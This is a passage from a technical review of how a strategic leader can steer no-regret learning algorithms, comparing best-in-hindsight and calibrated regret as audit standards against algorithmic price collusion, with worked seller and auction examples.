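During the first half, Left builds up a small lead and Mid a large deficit. After the leader switches to Down, the learner keeps playing Left for 50 rounds and then switches to Right. Mid would now earn it 1 every round, but Mid's total still includes the losses from the first half and doesn't catch up with Right's until the last round. The leader earns nothing for 550 rounds and 2 a round for the remaining 450, for an average of 0.9. As $e$ shrinks, the average approaches 1. An actual mean-based learner changes actions less sharply than this one, but Deng and colleagues prove that the difference reduces the leader's gain by only a vanishing share.

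The learner earns 50 from Left while the leader plays Up, loses 50 from Left after the switch, and gets nothing from Right, so its total is 0. Playing Left in every round would have earned −450, and playing Mid or Right in every round would have earned 0, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, it would have gained 1 in each of 450 rounds, so its calibrated regret is 0.45 per round.

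If the leader kept playing Down after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid and the leader would lose 2 a round. A leader facing any mean-based learner only needs to track the learner's running totals, so Deng and colleagues describe its problem as steering a point through a space with one dimension for each of the learner's actions. They did not find a way to compute the best route, but they conjecture that the leader never needs more steps than the learner has actions, whether it takes them once from the start or repeats them in a cycle.

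### The leader's own regret

The leader would also pass a regulator's test in this example, because its best-in-hindsight regret is exactly zero. It earned 900. With the learner's actions unchanged, always playing Down would have earned the same amount, from 0 on each of the 550 rounds of Left and 2 on each of the 450 rounds of Right. Always playing Up would have earned −900.

This doesn't depend on the simplified learner. Up and Down give the leader equal payoffs when the learner plays Left or Mid, but Down gives 4 more when the learner plays Right, so the leader can incur regret only in rounds where it plays Up and the learner plays Right. In the first half, a mean-based learner plays Left in all but a vanishing share of rounds, so the leader's regret vanishes too. Since the leader has only two actions, its calibrated regret also vanishes.

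The calculation above shows that both players in the 2019 game have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret and so meet the weaker standard. Their record of play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and it gives the leader far more than its Stackelberg value. The leader would also pass the stronger test, and only the learner, whose algorithm makes the exploitation possible, would fail it. Hartline and colleagues incorrectly state in their 2025 paper that the manipulator in this game has non-vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, and they present their own example, a pricing market, as stronger because its manipulator has vanishing regret.

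Both sellers gain in the pricing market, but the learner in the 2019 game does not. It earns 0, which it could have secured by always playing Right, and it would earn 1 in the equilibrium where the leader plays Down and the learner plays Mid. The leader is therefore exploiting the learner rather than colluding with it.

### Why calibrated regret caps the leader

Deng and colleagues also proved the cap. Hartline gives a shorter version of their proof, which starts by sorting the rounds by what the learner played.

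Let $V$ be the leader's Stackelberg value. For each learner action $b$, let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner played $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the leader's mix of actions in those rounds. Let $\rho_b$ be the average amount per round that the learner would have gained in those rounds by switching from $b$ to the best substitute. The learner's calibrated regret is then $r = \sum_b \beta_b \rho_b$.

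Suppose first that $\rho_b = 0$. Then $b$ is a best reply to $\alpha^b$. The leader could have committed to $\alpha^b$ from the start and got $b$ in reply (the definition of the Stackelberg value breaks ties in the leader's favour), so it earned at most $V$ on those rounds. If $\rho_b$ is positive but small, $b$ is nearly a best reply, and the leader earned at most $V + C\rho_b$ for some constant $C$ that depends only on the game. The constant exists because the most a leader can earn while keeping $b$ within $\rho_b$ of a best reply is the solution of a linear program, and $\rho_b$ enters it as the slack in the best-reply condition. Adding up over the learner's actions gives

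$$\text{leader's average payoff} \;\le\; \sum_b \beta_b\,(V + C\rho_b) \;=\; V + C r .$$

As $r$ tends to zero, so does the leader's advantage.

In the two-by-three game, $V = 0$ and $C = 2$. Right is within $\rho$ of a best reply only if the leader plays Up at least $(1-\rho)/2$ of the time, and the leader then earns at most $2\rho$. The learner's calibrated regret was 0.45 and the leader earned 0.9, so the bound holds with equality. The leader profited only because the learner failed to replace Right with Mid.

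A learner that keeps its calibrated regret low would not have made this mistake. As Hartline explains, it in effect starts a new record when it moves to Right, and that record soon shows that Mid would have been better. The learner would switch to Mid within a few rounds, and the leader would lose 2 a round for most of the second half.

The proof fails for best-in-hindsight regret, which lets gains on other actions offset the learner's mistakes on Right. When the learner has only two actions, the two standards are equivalent, so the cap holds for every no-regret learner. It also holds for every such learner in constant-sum games, where the learner loses whatever the leader gains.

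### The converse

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low calibrated regret is also necessary. If a learning algorithm has total calibrated regret $R$ on some sequence of payoffs over $T$ rounds, there is a game in which a leader can earn a total of $R/2$ more than $T$ times its Stackelberg value.

They build the game from the sequence that gave the algorithm trouble. Let $r^t_j$ be the learner's payoff from action $j$ in round $t$ of that sequence, and let $\pi$ be the replacement rule that would have gained it $R$. Give the leader one action for each round. If the leader plays action $t$ and the learner plays $j$, the learner gets $r^t_j$ and the leader gets

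$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r^t_{\pi(j)} - r^t_j\right),$$

which is half of what the learner would have gained by following the rule.

If the leader plays its actions in order, the algorithm receives the same payoffs as before and makes the same choices, so the leader collects $R/2$. But if the leader commits to a fixed mix and the learner best responds with some $j$, switching to $\pi(j)$ cannot improve the learner's payoff, so the leader's payoff is at most zero, and so is the Stackelberg value. A refinement cuts the number of leader actions from $T$ to $2^N$, where $N$ is the number of learner actions, so the game need not grow with the number of rounds.

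The two-by-three game already has nearly this form. When the learner plays Right, the leader's payoff is twice what the learner would gain by playing Mid.

Together, the two results imply that a learner is safe from steering in every game if and only if its calibrated regret vanishes. This strongly supports the stronger standard, but only where safety is needed in every game. Mansour and colleagues tailor their game to the algorithm's weakness, and a learner with high calibrated regret may still be safe in the market where it operates. A regulator who knows little about that market can't rely on this, but one who knows it well may be able to accept a weaker condition.

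### A leader facing a calibrated forecaster

The cap covers learners who best respond to calibrated forecasts, since their calibrated regret vanishes. Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang (2023), in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games*, prove the cap directly from calibration. They group the rounds by the learner's action, as in the proof that calibrated play approaches a correlated equilibrium. Calibration makes each action close to a best reply to the leader's play in those rounds. The leader therefore earns at most its Stackelberg value plus a term proportional to the calibration error.

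The proof requires forecasts to be right on average only within each of these groups, which is a weaker condition than full calibration. There are only as many groups as the learner has actions. Earlier methods were designed to calibrate every possible forecast separately, and their error grew exponentially with the number of actions available to the leader.

Haghtalab and colleagues also show that the leader can reach the Stackelberg value without knowing the learner's payoffs. The leader tries different mixes, repeating each until the learner's reply is clear, and then settles on one that is nearly optimal. This mix must be slightly more conservative than the ideal one, because small errors in the learner's forecasts could otherwise lead it to choose a different action. Their bound on the leader's speed applies only if the learner's forecasts are calibrated over any stretch of rounds, not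 just over the whole game. Even then the bound is very weak, because it includes a term that shrinks no faster than $T^{-1/14}$, a factor that is still about 0.37 after a million rounds.

Deng and colleagues show that a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any learner with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret by playing almost the same mix every round, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. So a learner with vanishing calibrated regret limits the leader's payoff as much as any no-regret learner can. In a pricing market, though, even the Stackelberg outcome may have prices above the competitive level.

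With more than one learner, the leader may not get even this minimum. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners each earn 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes, while the leader earns 1 from the second outcome and nothing from the first. If the learners start at the first outcome, they have no reason to leave it, and the leader gets 0 forever. Its Stackelberg value is 1, assuming the learners choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader. The leader can guarantee the most it could earn by committing to a strategy if the learners always replied with the correlated equilibrium that was worst for it.

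### How tightly the cap binds

The constant $C$ can be large, and then a small amount of regret leaves room for a lot of steering. Hartline illustrates this with a two-by-two game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 0, $\varepsilon$ |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only if it plays Up and the learner plays Left. Whenever the leader plays Up with positive probability, Right is slightly better for the learner, so the Stackelberg value is 0. If the learner plays Left anyway and the leader plays Up in a fraction $r/\varepsilon$ of rounds, the learner's regret is $r$ and the leader earns $r/\varepsilon$ per round, so $C = 1/\varepsilon$. For example, if $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the learner's regret is 0.006, the leader earns 0.6 per round.

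Any practical test must allow some regret. A tolerance that is small relative to the learner's profit may still let a leader gain a great deal if the learner is almost indifferent between actions that matter a lot to the leader.

### Learners with private types

Low calibrated regret, as defined so far, isn't enough to limit the leader to its Stackelberg value when the learner has private information that changes from round to round, such as the values of the buyer at the start of this section. Economists call this information the learner's type. Mansour and colleagues give a simple game in which a leader earns more than its Stackelberg value in the long run, even though the learner runs a separate algorithm with low calibrated regret for each type.

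A learner with types chooses a plan, with one action for each type, and its behaviour may not reveal which plans it was mixing. Suppose a buyer has two possible values and bids high half the time at each. It might be alternating between "always high" and "always low", or between "high only when my value is high" and "high only when my value is low". A rule that replaces one plan with another has different effects in the two cases, so there are several ways to define the regret.

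For each round, Mansour and colleagues choose the reading most favorable to the learner, and they prove that the cap holds if the resulting regret vanishes. But their algorithm's running time grows with the number of possible plans, which is about 2.5 million with 19 actions and five types.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, give a more practical definition, called profile swap regret. It uses only the average joint behaviour of the two players over the whole game. This average can be split into parts in which both players follow fixed strategies, and each split gives a total that the learner would gain by best responding in every part. Profile swap regret is the smallest such total. They prove that a learner that can see the leader's actions is safe from steering in these games exactly when this regret vanishes.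 They also give an efficient algorithm that makes it vanish, with total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. A learner that sees only its own possible payoffs needs the stricter definition by Mansour and colleagues.

Computing profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. An auditor with the complete record may therefore have no practical way to calculate whether a player met the standard, even if the player ran an algorithm that provably meets it.

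### Gradient-based learners in first-price auctions

In some markets, learners can resist steering even without low calibrated regret. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, study bidders who use online gradient ascent, which adjusts the bidding strategy a little each round in the direction that would have raised the bidder's payoff. They prove that total best-in-hindsight regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate, and that a strategic seller cannot earn more revenue on average than it would from the optimal one-round auction. Yet Hartline and colleagues (2026) point out that gradient ascent does not have vanishing calibrated regret in general.

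This is consistent with the converse, which says only that a leader could exploit such a learner in some game. The first-price auction is evidently not such a game. Kumar and colleagues rely on formulating the bidder's problem so that the bidder's payoff is a concave function of its strategy, so their result does not automatically carry over to sellers who set prices.

Two later papers show that learners other than gradient ascent can have the same protection. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) takes any no-regret learner and changes only its feedback. Instead of the payoff of each bid, the learner receives the gradient of the bidder's payoff with respect to its strategy, written as a function of how high its value ranks. If all bidders use learners converted this way, the auctioneer's average revenue cannot exceed that of the optimal auction. Cai,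 Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, give a similar conversion that learns faster. When the bidder knows the distribution of its own values, total regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$ for $K$ possible bids, compared with $\sqrt{TK}$ for gradient ascent. With 100 possible bids, the bound for gradient ascent is almost five times as large, ignoring constants.

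*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) lists as an open question whether online gradient ascent still resists steering in a setting the existing proof does not cover. At least in first-price auctions, a bidder could fail a test of calibrated regret even though no seller could exploit its algorithm.

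## A seller with private information about its buyers

Even without steering, a seller that charges a high price can pass the weaker test if it knows something about its buyers. The extra profit it earns on some of them can offset the profit it loses by overcharging the rest. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues used an example of this kind to argue for calibrated regret.

### The example

This example uses the two-seller market from the first section, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, uniform values, competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55, and monopoly prices of about 0.60 and 0.66. Seller 1 can now tell when a buyer values both products at 0.5 or less, which is true of a quarter of buyers. It charges these buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. Seller 2 can't tell the buyers apart and always charges 0.66.

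No low-value buyer will pay 0.66, so seller 1 has this group to itself. At 0.30 it sells to a tenth of all buyers and makes 0.20 on each sale, or 0.020 per round on average. No other price would earn more from this group. The remaining buyers face equal prices and choose the product they value more, if they value it at 0.66 or more. Seller 1 sells to $(1-0.66^2)/2 = 0.282$ of all buyers this way and makes 0.56 on each sale, or 0.158 per round on average. Its total profit is 0.178 per round.

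If seller 1 instead charged everyone the same price $p$, no higher than 0.66, it would sell to a share $0.942 - p$ of buyers and earn

$$(p - 0.1)(0.942 - p).$$

This is highest at a price of about 0.52, where seller 1 would earn 0.1773. It actually earned 0.1780, so its best-in-hindsight regret is −0.0007 and it passes the weaker test.

A single price of 0.52 would earn 0.019 more from the other buyers but lose the whole 0.020 from the low-value ones. If seller 1 replaces only the price of 0.66, it gains the 0.019 and keeps the 0.020. Its calibrated regret is therefore about 0.019 per round, and it fails the stronger test. (Hartline and colleagues replace 0.66 with 0.60, which gains 0.013 and is enough to make the point.)

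Matching the best single price is hard for a seller that knows nothing about its buyers, but Seller 1 knows enough to beat that target while overcharging three quarters of them. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) illustrates this problem with a tortoise and a hare who each have an hour to cover a mile. The tortoise has to hurry, but the hare can rest or run in circles and still finish in time.

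### Seller 2 fails both tests

Only one of the two sellers in the example passes the weaker standard, best-in-hindsight regret. At 0.66, seller 2 sells to the same 0.282 of buyers and makes 0.46 on each, for a profit of 0.130. At any price $q$ from 0.50 to 0.66, it would earn $(q-0.2)(0.942-q)$, which reaches its maximum of 0.138 at about $q=0.57$. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore about 0.008, and its calibrated regret is the same because it always posts the same price. If the weaker standard applied to both sellers, seller 2 would have to lower its price, which would end the arrangement.

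Only seller 2 gains from the high prices. If both sellers charged the other buyers competitive prices and seller 1 still charged low-value buyers 0.30, seller 1 would earn about 0.179, slightly more than it does at 0.66.

Small changes remove both weaknesses. If seller 1 charges the other buyers 0.60 instead of 0.66, its profit rises to 0.191, and both sellers earn more than at competitive prices. To hide seller 2 as well, let each seller recognise a different half of the low-value buyers, perhaps because they arrive through different websites. Seller 1 charges its half 0.30, seller 2 charges its half 0.35, and both charge everyone else 0.60. Regrets per round in the three versions are as follows:

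| Prices to other buyers | Seller 1, best-in-hindsight | Seller 1, calibrated | Seller 2, best-in-hindsight | Seller 2, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 and 0.66 (original) | −0.0007 | 0.0193 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |
| 0.60 and 0.66 | −0.0138 | 0.0062 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| 0.60 and 0.60, low-value buyers split | −0.0019 | 0.0081 | −0.0040 | 0.0016 |

In the last version, both sellers pass the weaker test and fail the stronger one. Both also earn more than they would by charging the other buyers competitive prices, though seller 1 gains very little. So Hartline and colleagues' conclusion is right, even though their own numbers support it for only one seller. But seller 2's calibrated regret is only 0.0016, so an audit would need a great deal of data to detect it.

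All three versions depend on information that is worth a lot to the seller. Hartline and colleagues acknowledged this about the original in 2025, when they built a second example in which neither seller has private information.

### Regret and what a seller knows

Camara and colleagues treat the different measures of regret as versions of one measure, which they call contextual regret. Let $z^t$ be the context in round $t$, meaning whatever the replacement rule may depend on. The seller's regret is

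$$\max_h \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\,u^t(h(z^t)) - u^t(p^t)\,\right],$$

where the rule $h$ assigns a price to each context. If the context never changes, this is best-in-hindsight regret. If the context is the seller's own price, it is calibrated regret. A seller checking its own performance could use everything it knew in each round as the context.

A regulator usually can't do that, because it doesn't know what the seller knew. But if the seller uses its information, its prices will vary with that information, and the regulator can see the prices. In the example, the regulator can tell from seller 1's price exactly which buyers had low values, so adding the seller's private signal to the context would not change its regret. Hartline and colleagues call this revealed information.

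Calibrated regret does not penalize an honest seller. If each price was the best reply given everything the seller knew at the time, it was also the best reply on average over the rounds in which the seller charged it. Sellers can also learn to use private signals well. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) gives a method for games in which the players' signals may be correlated. If every player uses the method, play approaches a Bayes correlated equilibrium, which extends correlated equilibrium to players with private signals. The time this takes grows only polynomially.

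Hartline connects this to a result that goes back to Robert Aumann. Suppose each seller sees a private signal about demand and best responds to how its rivals use their signals. An outsider who sees only demand and prices could describe the outcome as the work of a mediator who looks at demand and privately recommends a price to each seller. No seller would want to disobey, so the outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Conversely, any Bayes correlated equilibrium can arise without a mediator if each seller's private signal is the price the mediator would have recommended.

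The Bayes correlated equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes that competing sellers could reach given some private information. A regulator that doesn't want to guess what sellers know has to accept all of them, but it has no such reason to accept the additional outcomes that the weaker standard allows. A standard based on Nash equilibrium without private signals would be too strict, because it would reject seller 1 for giving low-value buyers a discount even if all its other prices were competitive.

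### Does allowing correlation allow collusion?

The standard permits prices that move together, as they do in a cartel, so a sceptic might say that it permits cartels. Hartline and colleagues reply that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, since sellers who respond to the same demand will change their prices together, like hotels that charge more on weekdays. Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, point out that prices also rise together under competition if every firm's costs rise.

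The reply shows that a standard must permit some correlation, but the sceptic is worried about correlation unrelated to demand or costs. Suppose the two sellers in the example have no information about buyers but toss a shared coin. On heads they charge 0.60 and 0.66 respectively, and on tails 0.50 and 0.55. On heads, seller 1 knows that its rival is charging 0.66, and it would earn 0.006 more by charging 0.52. Heads comes up half the time, so seller 1's calibrated regret is at least 0.003 per round and it fails the calibrated-regret standard.

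No other shared signal of this sort would do better in this market. If seller 1 had no rival, it would charge 0.55, where $(p-0.1)(1-p)$ is highest. Competition never makes a higher price more profitable, so any price above 0.55 earns seller 1 less than 0.55 would, whatever seller 2 charges. The corresponding limit for seller 2 is 0.60. A correlated equilibrium cannot include a price that is always worse than another. Once seller 1 can rule out rival prices above 0.60, its best reply is never above about 0.51. Repeating this argument, and a similar one for low prices, leaves only the competitive prices of about 0.50 and 0.55.

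In the modified rock-paper-scissors game of the first section, however, a mediator with no outside information raised both players' average score from −2 to 0. Sellers in some markets may similarly be able to use a meaningless shared signal to earn more than in any Nash equilibrium while passing the stronger test.

Shared information about buyers can also raise prices without collusion. *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026) studies two firms that each have some captive customers and compete for the rest. If somebody publicly sorts the customers into groups in the way most profitable for the firms, consumers are always worse off than under uniform pricing. A different sorting can benefit both firms and consumers. In either case, each firm is best responding, so both would pass a test of calibrated regret. A regulator that objected to the first sorting would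 have to restrict the customer data.

A regulator might try a stricter rule, under which correlation may exist but must not be useful to the sellers. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) studies the equilibria this rule would require, which are correlated equilibria in which every player could earn just as much by always playing some fixed action. The rule would allow neither measure of regret to be positive. It would also rule out negative best-in-hindsight regret, because a seller that earns more than it could have with any fixed price must have known something useful.

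The rule would catch seller 1, but it would also catch the hotels. Even if seller 1 charged competitive prices to everyone except the low-value buyers, its best-in-hindsight regret would be about −0.02. Sellers can compute the equilibria efficiently but cannot in general reach them by learning, which is a practical drawback. Hartline and colleagues, who proved this in 2026, argue for separating the information a seller needs to optimise from information that predictably helps sellers coordinate on high prices, rather than prohibiting all implicit exchange of information between algorithms. They leave open how a regulator would tell the two apart.

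### Information a seller ignores

Calibrated regret can only account for information that affects the seller's prices. Hartline and colleagues therefore concede that a seller can overcharge and still look competitive by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less, just as it can by hiding its true costs.

Ignoring useful information normally costs a seller money, but if its rivals ignore it too, they may all earn more. For example, suppose two shops sit at opposite ends of a one-mile street, and each pays $1 for every unit it sells. Buyers are spread evenly along the street, each must buy one unit, and travel costs them $1 a mile. If each shop charges everyone the same price, the equilibrium price is $2. Each shop then sells to half the buyers and earns an average of $0.50 per buyer on the street.

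Now suppose both shops know where each buyer lives and can set a different price for each one. They compete for each buyer separately. The farther shop will go as low as its cost of $1, so the nearer shop can charge $1 plus whatever the buyer saves on travel. Prices range from $2 for a buyer next door to one of the shops to $1 for a buyer in the middle. The average price is $1.50, and each shop's profit falls to $0.25 per buyer in the market.

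The shops therefore do better if they both ignore the addresses. They would also pass either test, because $2 is the best single price against a rival charging $2, so both measures of regret are zero. But if one shop used the addresses while its rival charged everyone $2, it could charge a buyer who lives $x$ miles away just under $3 - 2x$ dollars. It would sell to everyone on the street and earn almost $1 per buyer, nearly twice what it earns now. With the address as the context, a shop that ignores the addresses therefore has a regret of $0.50 per round.

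This is collusion by Hartline and colleagues' definition, since each shop's pricing is against its own interest given what the other charges. They accept that their test would miss it. They argue that a regulator can't see what a seller knows, and that courts already face the same difficulty with human sellers. They aim to deal only with the new problems that algorithms create. That is a reasonable limit for a test based only on a seller's own sales records, but pricing software tends to have far more data about buyers than a human manager would, so the existing problem may grow.

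A seller may also use its information only when doing so benefits it. Camara and colleagues show that neither best-in-hindsight nor calibrated regret rules this out. Under their own measure, counterfactual internal regret, if a player would reveal some information under one of its opponent's policies, it must also use that information under every other policy. Calculating this measure requires knowing how the player would have behaved under policies its opponent never adopted, which a seller's sales records don't show.

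Chassang and Ortner would close part of the gap by requiring a firm to run its pricing algorithm inside a "pricing wrapper", a second program that sets the actual price and keeps calibrated regret low. The wrapper has no access to the data behind the algorithm's recommendations, but it records each recommendation. It uses these records to keep a second kind of regret low: the gain from following the algorithm on the rounds when the firm charged a given price. If a shop's algorithm recommended prices based on addresses and the shop charged $2 regardless, this regret would be positive, and the wrapper would move the price towards the recommendations. The shops could still avoid this correction by never giving their algorithms the addresses.

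## A market where both sellers pass the test and prices still rise

The example in the previous section needs a seller that can recognise low-value buyers, but the weaker standard, vanishing best-in-hindsight regret, can be too weak to prevent high prices even in markets where nobody has such information. Hartline and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a second example. Demand is the same in every round and neither seller knows anything about individual buyers, yet one seller steers the other to high prices. Both sellers meet the weaker standard and earn more than in equilibrium.

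### The definition and the theorem

The definition of manipulation starts from whatever standard the regulator has chosen. Seller 2 uses an algorithm that meets it. Seller 1's algorithm manipulates seller 2's if the outcome has two properties:

1. Both sellers earn strictly more than in any correlated equilibrium of the one-round game.
2. Both sellers meet the standard.

The second property, which Hartline and colleagues call "undetectable", means only that neither seller fails this particular standard. Anyone who looked at the prices in their example would see them triple about halfway through.

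Under this definition, nobody can manipulate a seller when the standard is vanishing calibrated regret. If both sellers meet that standard, the record of their prices approaches a correlated equilibrium, so they cannot both earn more than in every correlated equilibrium. This is partly a matter of definition, because sellers who reached a correlated equilibrium with high prices would not count as manipulating anyone.

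The theorem concerns the weaker standard. There is a market with unchanging demand and no private information in which seller 1 can achieve all of the following against any mean-based seller 2 (a learner that almost never charges a price whose past record is clearly worse than another's):

- In a constant share of the rounds, both sellers very probably charge more than the equilibrium price.
- Both earn more per round than in any correlated equilibrium, by an amount that does not shrink as the game gets longer.
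- Both have vanishing best-in-hindsight regret.

The proof is an example, which adapts the two-phase plan from the game by Deng and colleagues to a pricing market.

### The market

Each seller can charge 0, 1, 2 or 3 and has no costs. One buyer arrives each round and buys the product whose value exceeds its price by more, choosing at random if the two are equal. Buyers' values are as follows, leaving out a tiny adjustment explained below:

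| Share of buyers | Value of product 1 | Value of product 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 3 | 3 |
| 36% | 3 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 3 | 0 |
| 11.2% | 0 | 3 |
| 3.3% | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 2 | 3 |

Every buyer values at least one product at 3, so everyone buys something. If both sellers charge the same price, the buyers with no preference (46 percent) split evenly between them, and the rest buy the product they prefer. Seller 1 then sells to 61.5 percent of buyers and seller 2 to 38.5 percent. A seller that undercuts its rival wins all the buyers with no preference.

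The average profits per round are below, with seller 1's first:

| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

A price of 0 earns nothing. Seller 1 earns more by charging 2 than by charging 1, whatever seller 2 charges. If seller 1 never charges 1, seller 2 always does best by charging 2, and seller 1's best reply to that is also 2. So the only correlated equilibrium is for both to charge 2, with profits of 1.23 and 0.77.

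Both sellers would earn 50% more if they both charged 3. But seller 2 could then raise its profit from 1.155 to 1.23 by undercutting seller 1. Seller 1 would have no reason to undercut, because that would reduce its profit from 1.845 to 1.70. To reach the high price, seller 1 only has to stop seller 2 from learning that charging 2 is the better reply.

### How seller 2 gets from 1 to 3

Seller 1 charges 1 for $T$ rounds and then 3 for $1.1T$ rounds. While seller 1 charges 1, seller 2 can earn about 0.385 in two ways. It can match the price and get half of the buyers with no preference, or it can give up those buyers and charge 3 to the 13 percent of all buyers who will still pay it. A price of 2 earns only 0.30, because it is too high to attract the buyers with no preference and sells to only 15 percent of all buyers.

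Seller 1 needs seller 2 to match the low price at this stage, so Hartline and colleagues adjust the buyers' values slightly to break the tie. When seller 1 charges 1, seller 2 then earns $0.385 - \varepsilon$ by charging 3 and $0.30 - \varepsilon$ by charging 2, for a small positive $\varepsilon$.

Take $T = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and suppose for simplicity that seller 2 always charges the price that would have earned the most so far. Its running totals are:

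| After round | Total for price 1 | Total for price 2 | Total for price 3 | Seller 2 charges next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 385.0 | 299.0 | 384.0 | 1 |
| 1,003 | 387.4 | 302.7 | 387.5 | 3 |
| 2,100 | 1,259.5 | 1,652.0 | 1,654.5 | (end) |
| 2,134 | 1,286.5 | 1,693.8 | 1,693.8 | 2, if play continued |

When seller 1 raises its price to 3, price 1 loses its small lead over price 3 within three rounds. From then on, seller 2 would earn most by charging 2. But price 2 starts 85 behind price 3 and gains only 0.075 on it each round, so catching up takes about 1,133 rounds. Seller 1 ends the game shortly before that.

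An actual mean-based learner changes its price more gradually and sometimes charges a price that isn't in the lead. Hartline and colleagues prove that these differences affect only a vanishing share of rounds, provided $\varepsilon$ is the square root of the tolerance $\gamma$ in the definition of a mean-based learner. They add that the result still holds if the sellers see only what each buyer did and not the average profits in the table.

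Both sellers earn about 2.4 percent more than they would have in equilibrium over the same $2.1T$ rounds. Seller 1 earns $0.615T$ in the low-price phase and $2.0295T$ in the high-price phase, for a total of $2.6445T$ instead of $2.583T$. Seller 2 earns $1.6555T$ instead of $1.617T$.

### Why both sellers pass

Against the other seller's actual prices, each fixed price would have earned the following:

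| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $1.574T$ | $1.260T$ |
| Always 2 | $2.640T$ | $1.653T$ |
| Always 3 | $2.6445T$ | $1.6555T$ |
| What it actually charged | $2.6445T$ | $1.6555T$ |

Best-in-hindsight regret vanishes for both sellers because the best fixed price, 3, would have earned each of them what they actually earned. They were already charging 3 in the high-price phase. In the low-price phase, charging 3 would have brought each of them a third as many buyers at three times the price, so their earnings would have been the same.

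Seller 1 earned only 0.002 a round more than it would have by always charging 2, and seller 2 only 0.001 more. These margins depend on how long the dear phase lasts relative to the cheap one. Seller 1 loses 0.155 in each cheap round by not charging 2, and gains 0.145 in each dear round by charging 3 instead of 2. It makes up the loss only if the dear phase is at least $0.155/0.145 = 1.07$ times as long as the cheap one. Seller 2 gains 0.085 in each cheap round by not charging 2 and loses 0.075 in each dear round, so its regret becomes positive once the dear phase is more than $0.085/0.075 = 1.13$ times as long. Both sellers pass only if the ratio of dear to cheap rounds is between 1.07 and 1.13.

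The test result also depends on when the regulator measures regret. At the end of the cheap phase, seller 1's best-in-hindsight regret is 0.155 a round, because a price of 2 would have earned 0.77 instead of 0.615. If the dear phase is as long as the cheap one, seller 1's regret is still 0.055 halfway through it, and seller 1 doesn't pass until the game is almost over. A regulator who tested the two phases separately would catch seller 1 in the cheap phase and seller 2 in the dear phase, where seller 2's regret is 0.075 a round. So the example is a stronger argument against measuring best-in-hindsight regret once over a whole record than against measuring it regularly.

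### What calibrated regret detects

Each seller charged a different price in each phase, so calibrated regret, the stronger measure, separates the phases even if the regulator does not know where they begin and end. If seller 1 had charged 2 whenever it charged 1, it would have gained 0.155 per round in $T$ of the $2.1T$ rounds, so its calibrated regret is about 0.074 per round. If seller 2 had charged 2 whenever it charged 3, it would have gained 0.075 per round in $1.1T$ rounds, so its calibrated regret is about 0.039. These regrets are 6 and 5 percent of the sellers' average profits, which makes them much easier to detect than seller 2's regret of 0.0016 in the last version of the previous section's example.

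Oddly, seller 1 fails the stronger test because it charged too little. In the high-price phase, its price of 3 is the best reply to seller 2's price of 3, so it has no regret there. All of its regret comes from the low-price phase, when buyers paid half the equilibrium price.

It makes sense to count this against seller 1 here, because the cheap phase leads seller 2 to charge 3 later. But a shop with no rival to steer would have the same regret in those rounds if it offered that low price as an introductory discount, because regret doesn't include the effect of today's price on tomorrow's profit. A regulator would need other evidence to decide whether a seller that failed in this way had done any harm.

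### What buyers lose

Both sellers charge the same price in nearly every round, so buyers pay $T$ in the cheap phase and $3.3T$ in the dear phase, for a total of $4.3T$. In equilibrium they would have paid $4.2T$. Their savings in the cheap phase offset most of the extra they pay in the dear phase, so the plan costs them only about 2.4 percent more overall.

Early and late buyers fare very differently, which the average does not show. At equal prices every buyer gets a product worth 3, so early buyers each get a surplus of 2, compared with 1 in equilibrium, and late buyers get none. If the same people buy throughout, their total surplus falls from $2.1T$ to $2T$, or by about 5 percent. But if the late buyers are different people, they lose their whole surplus, and the early buyers' gains do not compensate them.

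Hartline cites this result in his 2026 review as a reason not to audit best-in-hindsight regret, since a leader can steer a learner to outcomes that are worse for consumers. That is true here, but the weaker standard still keeps the harm small in this market. To see how small, let $g_1$ be the amount seller 1 would gain in a round by charging 2 instead of the price it charged, and let $g_2$ be the same for seller 2. For every pair of prices (ignoring $\varepsilon$),

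$$\text{what the buyer pays} \;\le\; 2.085 + 4g_1 + 20g_2 .$$

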